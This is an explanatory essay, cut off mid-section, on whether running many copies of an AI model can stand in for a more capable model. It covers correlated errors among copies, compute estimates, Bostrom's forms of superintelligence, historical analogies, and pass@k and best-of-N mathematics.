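# Parallel copies and new capabilities in advanced AI

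## What it means to copy an AI system and what it means to improve it

An AI system can do more if its operator runs many copies of it at once or if its developer gives it a new ability. Copying requires only more computers, while adding an ability requires training, the slow and expensive process by which the system learns. Forecasts about advanced AI often combine copying and improvement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that by about 2027 clusters of computers would be able to run millions of instances of a powerful AI, each working at superhuman speed. Fortune (2026) reported that he compared the result to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. His forecast covers both how many copies there will be and how good each one will be. Whether enough copies could make up for a lack of ability in each one is a separate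 question, and the answer affects how fast AI might advance and how dangerous it might become.

### Weights, context and instances

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the usual stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and rewards for good answers. The weights hold whatever the model has learned, and once training stops they stay the same until the developer trains the model again.

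To use the model, a computer applies the weights to a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces an answer one token at a time. The model's context is the text it has to work from at a given moment: the user's request, any accompanying documents, and what the model has written so far. The context has a maximum length, and nothing in it alters the weights. An instance, or copy, is one running process of the model with its own context. Two instances of the same model differ only in their contexts and in the randomness involved in choosing each token.

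Compute is computation considered as a resource. Training compute goes into setting a model's weights, and inference compute goes into running the model afterwards. A new copy requires only inference compute. The weights are a file, and once one set is loaded onto a group of chips, it can serve many instances at the same time, though each instance needs some memory for its own context.

Training a new model costs far more than running a copy of an existing one. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that it costs between $1 and $10 for GPT-5 to do a debugging task that takes a programmer an hour. The pre-training money would pay for 20 to 200 million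 such tasks.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, distinguish two kinds of improvement. An efficiency improvement lets a new system use less compute or data to do what the old one did. A capability improvement lets it do things the old one could not do, or do the same things better. Efficiency improvements at inference in effect allow more copies to run on the same chips, so they belong with copying. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to weigh the two kinds against each other in a single measure of progress.

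### How copies differ from a human workforce

A developer who wants ten thousand more instances of an AI system can just start them, while a firm that wants ten thousand more engineers has to find them and wait for them to learn the job. Each new instance begins with everything in the weights, and a document placed in its context can often supply the knowledge it lacks about its particular task in seconds. Improvements from training spread just as easily, because every instance started from the new weights has them. Epoch AI points out that millions of instances that learned from their work and shared the results could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. This sharing takes a deliberate step, because what an instance works out in its context is lost when the process ends unless the instance saves it or the developer trains on it.

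But copies with the same knowledge also have the same gaps and false beliefs. Ten thousand human engineers have had different educations, so one may not share another's false belief.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the effect with Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models whose weights anyone can download. They then split the error of each answer into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and a remainder that varies from copy to copy. Averaging over copies removes only the remainder. If ρ is the shared part's proportion of the total variance, then N copies are worth

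N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimators. The median ρ was 0.906, so thirty copies were worth about 1.1. Pooling thirty answers reduced the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7%, whereas thirty estimators without the shared error would have reduced it by 74 to 79%. Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies debate for three rounds, which brought their answers closer together and left the shared error where it was.

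These models were small and well behind the best of 2026, and the questions themselves may account for part of the effect, because different models also tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. But copies of stronger models also seem to err together. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026), three copies of a model observed a teammate and tried to infer something hidden about it, such as the convention it followed in the card game Hanabi. A single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and a single copy of the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. All three copies were wrong together 16% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 9% with Opus 5.5. If their errors had been independent, these rates would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. So when one copy erred, the other two also erred about half the time with the weaker model and about four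 times in five with the stronger one. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a second copy is less likely to catch them.

People also share blind spots, though Beaumaster and Schrater found a milder version of the pattern in human judgements. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 forecasting questions, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figure comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is wide. The high correlation across companies also suggests that an operator cannot solve the problem simply by adding other companies' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide more when the models are individually accurate, and more still when they share a developer or a base architecture.

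How much the sameness of the copies matters depends on the work. If they all answer one question and nobody can check the answers, a million copies may be little more useful than one. The sameness matters less if each copy does a different part of a large job, although the copies will make the same kind of mistake on similar parts.

### How many copies the hardware can run

The argument that there will be very many copies starts from how much computation training takes. By the usual approximation, training a network with N weights on D tokens requires 6ND arithmetic operations, because the computer has to process each token and then work out a correction to every weight. Generating a token with the trained network requires about 2N operations, so the computation used for training would be enough to generate about 3D tokens. If a model learned from ten trillion tokens in three months, the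 cluster that trained it could in principle write thirty trillion in the next three, or a third of a trillion a day. In practice it would write fewer, because memory access tends to slow chips down when they generate text token by token. Still, a single instance could write only a tiny fraction of that, so a developer who wants to use the whole cluster has to run a great many instances at once.

Chan and colleagues do the sum for a whole company's inference compute, which is a larger and more useful figure than the capacity one training run leaves behind. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced on average 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count this as one researcher's working day. Then

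10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers,

or twenty million. They allow a factor of ten in either direction for the tokens in a researcher-day, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

These figures measure output, and the number of running instances is smaller. If an instance writes fifty tokens a second around the clock, it produces 4.3 million tokens a day, equal to nearly nine researcher-days, so about 2.3 million instances would do the work of the twenty million researchers.

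This estimate depends on several assumptions. Chan and colleagues state the most important one, which is that a system with the skill of an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as present systems do. If expert work took a hundred times as many tokens, the twenty million would shrink to 200,000. The estimate also requires all of the inference compute to go to research, although OpenAI has around a billion users to serve, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Finally, it requires all of that compute to be used for running more instances. A developer could instead give each instance more compute to think with, an option that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explicitly excludes by assumption in a similar calculation.

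The conversion from tokens to human work is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI, whose method Chan and colleagues follow, tried two rates. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Judging by software tasks that both people and GPT-5 have done, the model needs between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match a day of human work. Epoch AI combined the two rates and estimated that OpenAI's hardware in autumn 2025 was equivalent to 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by an estimate of what the human brain uses, gives only about 100,000. OpenAI's hardware has grown since. Epoch AI's calculation assumed the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, and it later put the total at 1.7 million by the end of 2025. The exact number of workers is unreliable,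 but even the lowest of these estimates is far above the 10,000 or so people who work at the leading AI companies.

Epoch AI limits its estimate of 7 million workers to tasks that AI systems can already do. People can still do many tasks that AI systems cannot, however much inference compute those systems use.

### Capability and range

Two terms help to say exactly what copies add. A capability is an ability that a single instance has because of its weights and shows when given adequate time, tools and prompting. A system's range is the set of tasks it completes at a stated reliability within a stated time and budget, whether the system consists of one instance or a million.

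Suppose that a model translates well from French into English and takes two minutes per document. A client wants a thousand documents translated within an hour. One instance can translate only thirty in that time. Thirty-four instances can finish the job, so the system can now do the task even though no instance has learned anything. The client then sends a document in a language that the model never learned. Adding instances does not help, because every copy has the same gap, and a vote among a thousand bad translations still selects a bad one. The developer has to train the model on the language, and every copy of the new weights will then have the capability.

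In practice, a model rarely lacks a language altogether. Bengio and colleagues note that performance tends to decline in languages that make up less of the training data. Much also depends on what counts as "adequate" in the definition. If one instance could translate the document after a week with a grammar and a dictionary in its context, it already had the capability, and its users had just failed to bring it out.

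By definition, more copies cannot change the capability of any one instance. The more important question is whether many copies together could complete a task that a single instance could not complete with any amount of time, tools and prompting. If they could, adding copies would effectively create a new capability. Chan and colleagues, who discuss copies that do AI research, allow that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a mind with this kind of advantage over people a "quality superintelligence".

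In autumn 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI still considered the question open. It quoted Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who attributed less than a tenth of the credit for a mathematical result to the use of many agents, although 10,000 of them had produced it together. It also described an experiment by researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley in which a team of agents finished one task that a single agent never completed.

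Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks and combining their results into an answer to the whole. In the example of the unknown language, one copy might look up each word in a dictionary, another might apply the rules for verb endings, and a third might put the sentence together. The model's training covered looking things up and following rules, but not this language. This raises the question of whether a system can complete a task that its training did not cover through steps that its training did cover. The question is separate from the one about the number of copies, because one instance could also take the steps in turn. If a system often can, then a list of what a model has learned is a poor guide to what many copies of it could do.

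## When would the difference be one of kind?

Whether many copies could stand in for a better system depends on what "better" means. The usual terms come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three ways for a mind to far exceed a human one. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. The reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quote his example of a simulated human brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as a biological one and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and, as EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines it, must vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains, so no present company or government qualifies. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively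 smarter".

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, explains in *Superintelligence 5* (2014) that Bostrom separates a system's direct reach from its indirect reach. Direct reach covers the tasks a system can do itself, and it differs between the three forms. A collective, for example, is especially good at tasks that divide into parts its members can do at the same time. Indirect reach also covers whatever the system could do after building something better. Bostrom thinks the three forms have equal indirect reach, since each could eventually produce the others. A claim that copies cannot match a better system must therefore be about direct reach. If ten thousand copies train a stronger model and it does the task, that counts only as indirect reach for the copies.

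### Why the definition of quality is circular

Copies seem least able to supply quality, which is also the form that Bostrom defines least well. He explains superior quality as being qualitatively smarter, which is circular. A review of the book, *machine learning futures 6* (2016), criticizes him for never defining intelligence and proposes defining it as the use of information to take decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. This definition avoids the circularity, but it makes intelligence a quantity. One mind can save more energy than another, and it is hard to see what a further difference in quality would be.

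The same happens with a more rigorous measure. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a long survey from Google DeepMind, start from the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where μ runs over all computable environments, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there. Nobody can compute the score exactly, but it is useful as an ideal. Genewein and colleagues point out that it makes intelligence a continuum, and that two agents with similar scores may be good at very different things. A higher score therefore cannot establish a difference in kind. To find one, it is necessary to compare the tasks that each system can and cannot do.

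Bostrom's own illustrations suggest a difference of kind. According to Grace, he compares quality superintelligence to the advantage that people have over other animals, or over people who lack a particular cognitive ability. She describes it as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, notes that Bostrom likens the gap between a superintelligence and people to the gap between a man and a mouse, rather than the gap between Einstein and everyone else. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan offers one candidate for a better kind of mind, an AI that does not share the human habit of dividing the world into subject and object. But he does not show that such a mind could do anything that a very large number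 of ordinary minds could not.

### Parallel and collective superintelligence

Bostrom's collective form covers two arrangements that later writers have wanted to separate. A commenter on an introductory AISafety.info article about whether corporations are superintelligent proposed the terms "parallel" and "collective". In a strictly parallel system, such as a set of independent copies, the members do not communicate, so any advantage has to come from chance differences between their decisions or from members guessing what the others will do. A collective system, such as a team, also organises its members' work.

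The commenter sees no reason why a clever enough arrangement of human-level minds could not match a deeper mind or even a faster one. The claim about speed is hard to accept because, as AISafety.info points out, no number of people could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. Grace adds that companies, governments and academic fields tend to be slower than the people in them. If somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, the chain that owns it responds no faster than a single person would, and any extra intelligence went into procedures the chain worked out months earlier.

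The claim about depth is more plausible, because individual neurons understand nothing, yet a suitable arrangement of them makes a mind. This shows that an arrangement of simple parts can be deeper than its parts, but not that people or AI systems could find the right way to arrange themselves.

### Three tests

Suppose one copy of a system, a group of copies and a better system all face the same task. Three questions help decide whether they differ in kind.

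1. Could one copy with unlimited time and memory do what the group does?
2. Could any finite number of copies do what the better system does?
3. Do the answers change when there is a deadline?

The answer to the first question is nearly always yes. Suppose that N copies work together for T steps and exchange messages. A single copy could take each member's first step in turn, recording each member's state, then take all the second steps, and so on. It would reach the same result after N × T steps, although it would need room for N sets of notes. Grace reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a group needs a task it can divide, its members have to communicate, and none of them is as fast as a comparable speed intelligence. She suggests that such an intelligence could do anything the collective can do, at least as well. The one counterexample she considers is diversity, since members of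 a human group know different things, but she replies that a single fast system could try different approaches at different times. The counterexample is weaker still for copies of one model, which share their knowledge and many of their errors.

The exceptions arise when timing matters. A company can sell coffee in thousands of places at the same moment, which one employee could not do however long he lived.

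If one copy, given enough time, can do the work of any number of copies, the second question becomes whether one copy could ever do what the better system does. For a purely computational task, the answer is again yes in principle, since a person with enough paper could carry out any computer program by hand. The answer is no when the copies lack information that they have no way to get. For example, a system trained on a language can read it at once, but copies that weren't trained on it could never read it if they had no texts, speakers or dictionaries to learn it from.

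Deadlines change many of these answers. In the table below, the worker is a person or an AI instance of ordinary ability and speed. A single worker would miss every deadline.

| Task and deadline | One worker, no deadline | Many workers, no deadline | Many workers, with the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a thousand documents in an hour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write an operating system in a minute | Yes | Yes | No |
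| Play perfect chess within a lifetime | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read an unknown language, with nothing to learn it from, in a year | No | No | No |

The tests give different results for the first three tasks. Without a deadline, a single worker can do everything the group can, so the group differs from its members only in degree, but if the documents must be translated within an hour, the group can do something no member can. On the operating system and chess tasks, a fast enough system can do what no number of workers can, but only because of the deadline. Perfect chess would be slow work even for a superintelligence because, as Genewein and colleagues note, it requires searching more possible games than even very advanced computers could get through. The unknown language is the only task that separates the better system from the copies with or without a deadline.

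A test without a deadline is too lenient to be of much practical use, but adding one makes the result depend on its length. Genewein and colleagues deal with this by choosing specific numbers. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI (artificial superintelligence) should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. Thirty thousand people working for ten years would put in 300,000 person-years, or about 7,500 careers of forty years. The restriction to 2010 technology prevents the experts from building an ASI and letting it solve the problem, which would be an example of Bostrom's indirect reach.

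They set the bar this high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives, and they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. The definition therefore measures how much a system can do, whether through quality or numbers. They also considered a definition closer to a difference in kind, under which a system is an ASI if it performs just as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They rejected it partly because readers might take it to mean that people would be obsolete, although the system would still need people to produce results that people find worthwhile.

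### Einstein and the ten thousand physicists

A familiar argument that numbers cannot replace quality concerns general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. AISafety.info claims that ten thousand average physicists working together to invent the theory for the first time would probably fail where Einstein succeeded, because he was thinking on a qualitatively higher level. The argument needs several premises:

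1. Collaboration helps with a task to the extent that the task divides into parts that one member can manage.
2. The discovery of general relativity included at least one step that did not divide.
3. No average physicist could have taken that step.
4. If no member of a group can take an indivisible step, the group cannot take it either.
5. Therefore ten thousand average physicists would have failed, and since Einstein succeeded, his ability differed from theirs in kind.

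Einstein's 1907 idea that a person in free fall does not feel his own weight is a natural candidate for the indivisible step, as is his later conclusion that gravity must therefore be a matter of geometry. Nobody has tested whether ten thousand average physicists would have missed these ideas. There is only one historical case, and in it the other physicists mostly worked on other things and were not organised to look for a new theory of gravity, so their failure to find it first is weak evidence about what they could have found together.

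Einstein also had help. His friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the mathematics of curved spaces, Michele Besso worked with him on the orbit of Mercury, and in November 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same equations. Genewein and colleagues add that Einstein could not have derived the theory if he had had to farm or hunt for his food, even if he had every relevant book. Much of the work was therefore divided among people, which limits the second premise. This weakens the third premise less, because Grossmann and Hilbert were far from average, and the farmers who fed Einstein gave him time to think but did not work on the theory.

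The third premise is weaker than it looks for another reason. Average physicists now learn general relativity at university, so they can understand the idea, and their difficulty would have been in finding it. If they could also have recognised the right idea among many wrong ones, the discovery would have been partly a search, and having more physicists would have made success more likely. Suppose that each of ten thousand physicists had an independent chance of one in ten thousand of hitting on the idea. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%. If each physicist's chance was one in a trillion, the chance that any of them would succeed falls to about one in 100 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

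Strictly speaking, the fourth premise is false, because ten thousand people with pencils could in principle simulate Einstein's brain without any of them understanding physics. In practice, this would be far too slow. On a common estimate, a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If each person did one operation per second and never had to wait for the others, the group would need over three thousand years to reproduce one second of Einstein's thought. There may be much better ways to organise them, but the argument's defender can reasonably ask for an example. With a deadline of a few decades, the premise may well hold for every kind of organisation that anyone knows how to build.

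The argument is stronger in one respect when applied to AI, because people vary in talent while copies of a model are nearly identical. Bostrom imagines an Earth so populous that, if one person in ten billion had the talent of a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive at once. Adding more copies of a model does not produce exceptional minds in the same way.

Even for people, the relation between population and discovery is unclear. In a comment on Grace's reading guide, Phil Goetz reported that he had counted the major advances on four historical lists, and that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about the same factor, which would leave the total roughly constant, and he blamed the way science is organised. Other commenters thought that earlier scientists had made the easier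 discoveries. One who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that each experiment in the field had to be more complicated than the last. The counts fit both explanations. Better organisation could remove the obstacle Goetz described, but if the remaining problems are harder, they would slow down AI copies as well as people.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test that could replace some of this speculation. Genewein and colleagues quote him asking in 2025 whether an AI system with only the information available to Einstein in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He thought the systems of that time clearly could not. The test would be more informative if researchers varied the number of copies. If one copy failed and ten thousand succeeded, that would be strong evidence against the fourth premise. If all ten thousand failed,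 that would support the argument, though only for that model and that way of organising the copies. The researchers would also have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training data and their own hints.

### Kasparov against the World

A 1999 chess game pitted one exceptional player against a crowd. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the other side, and more than 50,000 people did. This team, called the World, had about a day for each move and played the one with the most votes. Four young players, including the 15-year-old Irina Krush, gave official advice, while other participants argued over their analysis on a public forum. On the tenth move the World played a new idea that Krush had recommended. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

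This game supports both sides of the argument. The World lost, although its members spent far more hours on the position than Kasparov could have. But together they gave him one of the hardest games of his career, while a typical voter playing alone would have lost quickly. Organisation evidently made the group much stronger than its average member.

It is less clear that the group was stronger than its best members. The World had help from expert players and chess computers, and voters could follow Krush's advice even if they couldn't have found her moves themselves. So some of the group's strength may have come from recognising good advice, which is useful only if somebody can give it. Fifty thousand copies of one weak player would have had no stronger player to follow, and if they all misunderstood the position in the same way, they would have confirmed the mistake by voting.

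The deadline matters in this case too. At one second per move, the World could not have held a vote. With unlimited time and memory, a beginner who knew the rules could have checked every possible continuation and avoided every mistake, because the number of possible games is finite. The World's performance with a day per move was somewhere in between, and a single game doesn't show how much a longer discussion or a larger crowd would have changed it.

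### Is a single mind already a group?

The tests assume that one mind and a group of minds are clearly distinct. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas reject this assumption in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They argue that human intelligence is already collective, and that its great advances came from new forms of social organisation. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then coordinated people over periods longer than a lifetime. In their example, a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. They expect AI to develop in the same way, through societies of people and AI agents in which agents copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and recombine the results.

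They find such societies inside single models as well. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason at length before they answer. The models' written reasoning contained exchanges between different points of view, with questions and corrections. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, the models did better on hard problems, and the researchers concluded that it partly explains the models' accuracy. The pattern emerged when developers rewarded correct answers, though nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves.

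This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but it does not show that a group is more capable than an individual. If one instance can hold the whole debate in its own context, it can do what the group does, which is the usual answer to the first test. The habit also came from training, which changed the weights that every copy inherits. A developer could not have produced it by starting more instances of the earlier model. The accounting system did contain more information than the scribe knew, but that leaves open whether he could have kept all the accounts himself with unlimited time. Evans and colleagues are more convincing when they say that even an exceptional individual depends on what a society has already worked out. Einstein inherited calculus and electromagnetism, and any AI system in his place would need them too.

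Genewein and colleagues fall between this view and Bostrom's. They accept that running more instances does not make any individual model more intelligent, but they regard collectives of AGI systems as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, along with larger models, new kinds of algorithm and AI that improves AI. They imagine millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, and find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence. However, their example increases speed as well as number, and the speed alone would let the system meet deadlines that no number of instances running at ordinary speed could meet.

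They also suggest that a collective could become an agent, an idea they take from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that an organised group can have beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members. For example, a committee of three might approve a project only if it is safe, legal and affordable. Each member doubts a different condition, so each would reject the project. But each condition has the support of the other two members, so if the committee votes on the conditions and follows its rule, it approves a project that all its members oppose. The approval belongs to the committee as a whole, and nobody could predict it from the members' opinions of the project alone.

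Genewein and colleagues think that an automated corporation could be an agent of this kind and, like a research institute, solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. These are separate claims. The committee has a judgement that none of its members has, but any one of them could have counted the votes, so it has gained no new ability. The example also depends on the members disagreeing. Identical copies with the same information would mostly have the same doubts, so the committee would just repeat the view of any one of them. Copies that had read different documents might disagree in useful ways. Genewein and colleagues say that human groups gain from working in parallel and from having specialists, while today's AI groups often gain only from the parallel work. They consider it an open question how far a group of copies with different instructions could do better.

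The difference matters most for problems that require new ideas. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, has proposed that systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. The paper illustrates this "abstraction barrier" with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only pre-Newtonian knowledge. According to the paper, such a model is highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity by reasoning. The paper also suggests that even if the barrier kept every instance at the human level, a large enough collective might still become superintelligent.

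This suggestion is hard to reconcile with their own definition. Large groups of human experts do sometimes form new concepts, and an ASI has to outperform them on virtually all tasks. If the individual instances cannot form new concepts, the collective would have to form them as a group, and its size and speed don't explain how it could. Without such an explanation, the collective might far exceed people on work that uses existing concepts and still fail Hassabis's test.

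## Independent copies: what repeated attempts can and cannot add

The simplest way to use many copies is to have each one attempt the whole task without seeing the others' work, then pick one of the results. Ten thousand physicists each working alone to find general relativity would be such a group. The benefit of adding members depends on how likely a single member is to succeed and on whether anyone can tell which member did.

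### The chance that at least one copy succeeds

Suppose that one copy solves a task with probability p, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probabilities of failure multiply, and k copies all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) traces this measure to HumanEval, a set of programming problems for testing AI models. Its value depends heavily on p:

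| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.00000001 | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula also gives the number of copies of a weaker model needed to match a better one. If the better model succeeds half the time, an operator needs about 0.69/p copies of the weaker one. That is 69 copies if p is 0.01 and 6,900 if p is 0.0001, but no number is enough if p is zero.

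Attempts by copies of one model can be treated as independent, even though the copies share their knowledge and many of their errors. Whatever they share is already part of p, the chance that one attempt at a given problem succeeds, and each copy makes its random choice of tokens independently. Bay and Yearick (2026) checked this in *When More Sampling Hurts* with five sets of 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. After allowing for the difficulty of each problem, they found a correlation of only 0.0007 between attempts.

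The copies' shared strengths and weaknesses show up as variation in p from task to task. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on average. If p is 0.5 on every task, ten attempts solve 99.9% of the tasks. If p is 1 on half of the tasks and 0 on the rest, ten attempts solve 50%, and further attempts add nothing. Putting the average p into the formula therefore never underestimates the share of tasks solved, and usually overestimates it.

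The same reasoning limits scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Suppose p is zero on 40% of a benchmark's tasks and 0.1 on the other 60%. One attempt per task solves 6% of the benchmark, ten attempts solve 39%, and a hundred solve almost exactly 60%. Even a million copies would not raise the score above 60%.

Real benchmarks seldom have such a clean division, and scores on them can keep rising over many attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave several models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt, and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43%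 with a single attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price. All of these models are now far behind the best, but copies of a weaker model were able to replace a stronger one on these tasks, where a computer could check the answers.

Later gains require many more attempts, however. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. On any one problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with k, as the formula implies. But the problems still unsolved after many attempts are mostly those with a very small p. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many attempts would leave about a tenth of the failures. Progress is slower if more of the problems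 have p near zero. When the density of problems near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), failures fall as k^(−b), so with b = 0.3, halving them takes ten times as many attempts.

### Is the chance ever exactly zero?

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a non-zero probability at each step, so it has some chance of producing any finite text. Brown and colleagues point out that such a model would solve every problem if it had unlimited attempts. The same is true of a program that picks tokens at random, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular 100-token answer only about once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts.

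Operators can also make p exactly zero through their sampling settings. They often discard the least likely tokens at each step, for instance by keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If every correct answer needs a token that this rule discards, no copy will ever produce a correct answer.

A small enough p is zero in practice. At a thousand tokens per attempt, the 10¹³ tokens a day that Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI would allow ten billion attempts a day, or 3.7 trillion a year. If p were 10⁻¹⁵, a year of attempts would have less than one chance in 200 of producing a success. If a developer then trained the model until p reached 0.5, the model would have a new capability as far as its users were concerned, even though only a probability had changed.

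Experiments usually cannot show whether a small p is zero. Brown and colleagues tried eight Pythia models, which had little programming in their training data, and all eight failed every contest problem in 10,000 attempts. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, re-examined the released data and found that the much stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also failed 10,000 times on 87 of 140 contest problems. If p were above 0.0003 on one of these problems, the chance of 10,000 straight failures would be less than 5%. But p might be 0.0001, in which case another 10,000 attempts would probably produce a success, or 10⁻³⁰, in which case no feasible number would.

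Singh and Singh also prove that the results of n attempts at each task do not, in general, determine pass@k for any k above n, even with unlimited tasks. Sixteen attempts can hardly distinguish a task with p = 0 from one with p = 0.001, although the second has a 63% chance of being solved at least once in a thousand attempts. Using the same released data, they calculated the highest and lowest failure rates after 1,000 attempts that would fit the results of 16 attempts per task. The two rates differed by a factor of 1.5 in one case and more than 2,600 in another. Forecasts for larger numbers of copies therefore depend on an assumption about how many tasks have a very small p. So do many claims, based on pass@k, about whether training has added an ability or only made it more frequent.

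### The best of many scores

Many tasks have no single right answer, and one copy's work can be a little better or worse than another's. Suppose that its quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that one draw exceeds the mean by more than tσ falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of N draws should lie near the level that one draw in N exceeds, where e^(−t²/2) = 1/N. Solving for t gives an expected best of about

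μ + σ√(2 ln N)

for large N. The approximation runs somewhat high, as a comparison with the exact values shows:

| Number of draws (N) | Expected best, exact | Expected best, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | μ + 1.5σ | μ + 2.1σ |
| 100 | μ + 2.5σ | μ + 3.0σ |
| 10,000 | μ + 3.9σ | μ + 4.3σ |
| 1,000,000 | μ + 4.9σ | μ + 5.3σ |

The best of a hundred copies should score about 2.5 standard deviations above a typical copy, and the best of a million only about 2.4 more than that. If a model's essays average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, the best of a hundred should score about 72.5 and the best of a million about 84. If training then raises the average to 75 with the same spread, a typical essay from the new model will beat the best of a hundred from the old one. The best of a hundred from the new model should score about 87.5, which is higher than the expected best of a million from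 the old one.

The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Copies help more if exceptional results are more common than the curve predicts, and less if scores have a maximum that many attempts already approach. The σ in the formula must also be the standard deviation among attempts at the same task. In the experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič, about 90% of the variance was shared by all copies of a model. If that held for quality, the standard deviation between copies would be only 0.32 times the total, and the best of a hundred copies would be 0.8 total standard deviations above the average instead of 2.5.

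### Checking the answers

Both formulas assume that somebody can identify the best attempt. A verifier is a procedure, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for formal mathematics, that scores a candidate answer. Best-of-N means running N independent attempts and keeping the one the verifier scores highest.

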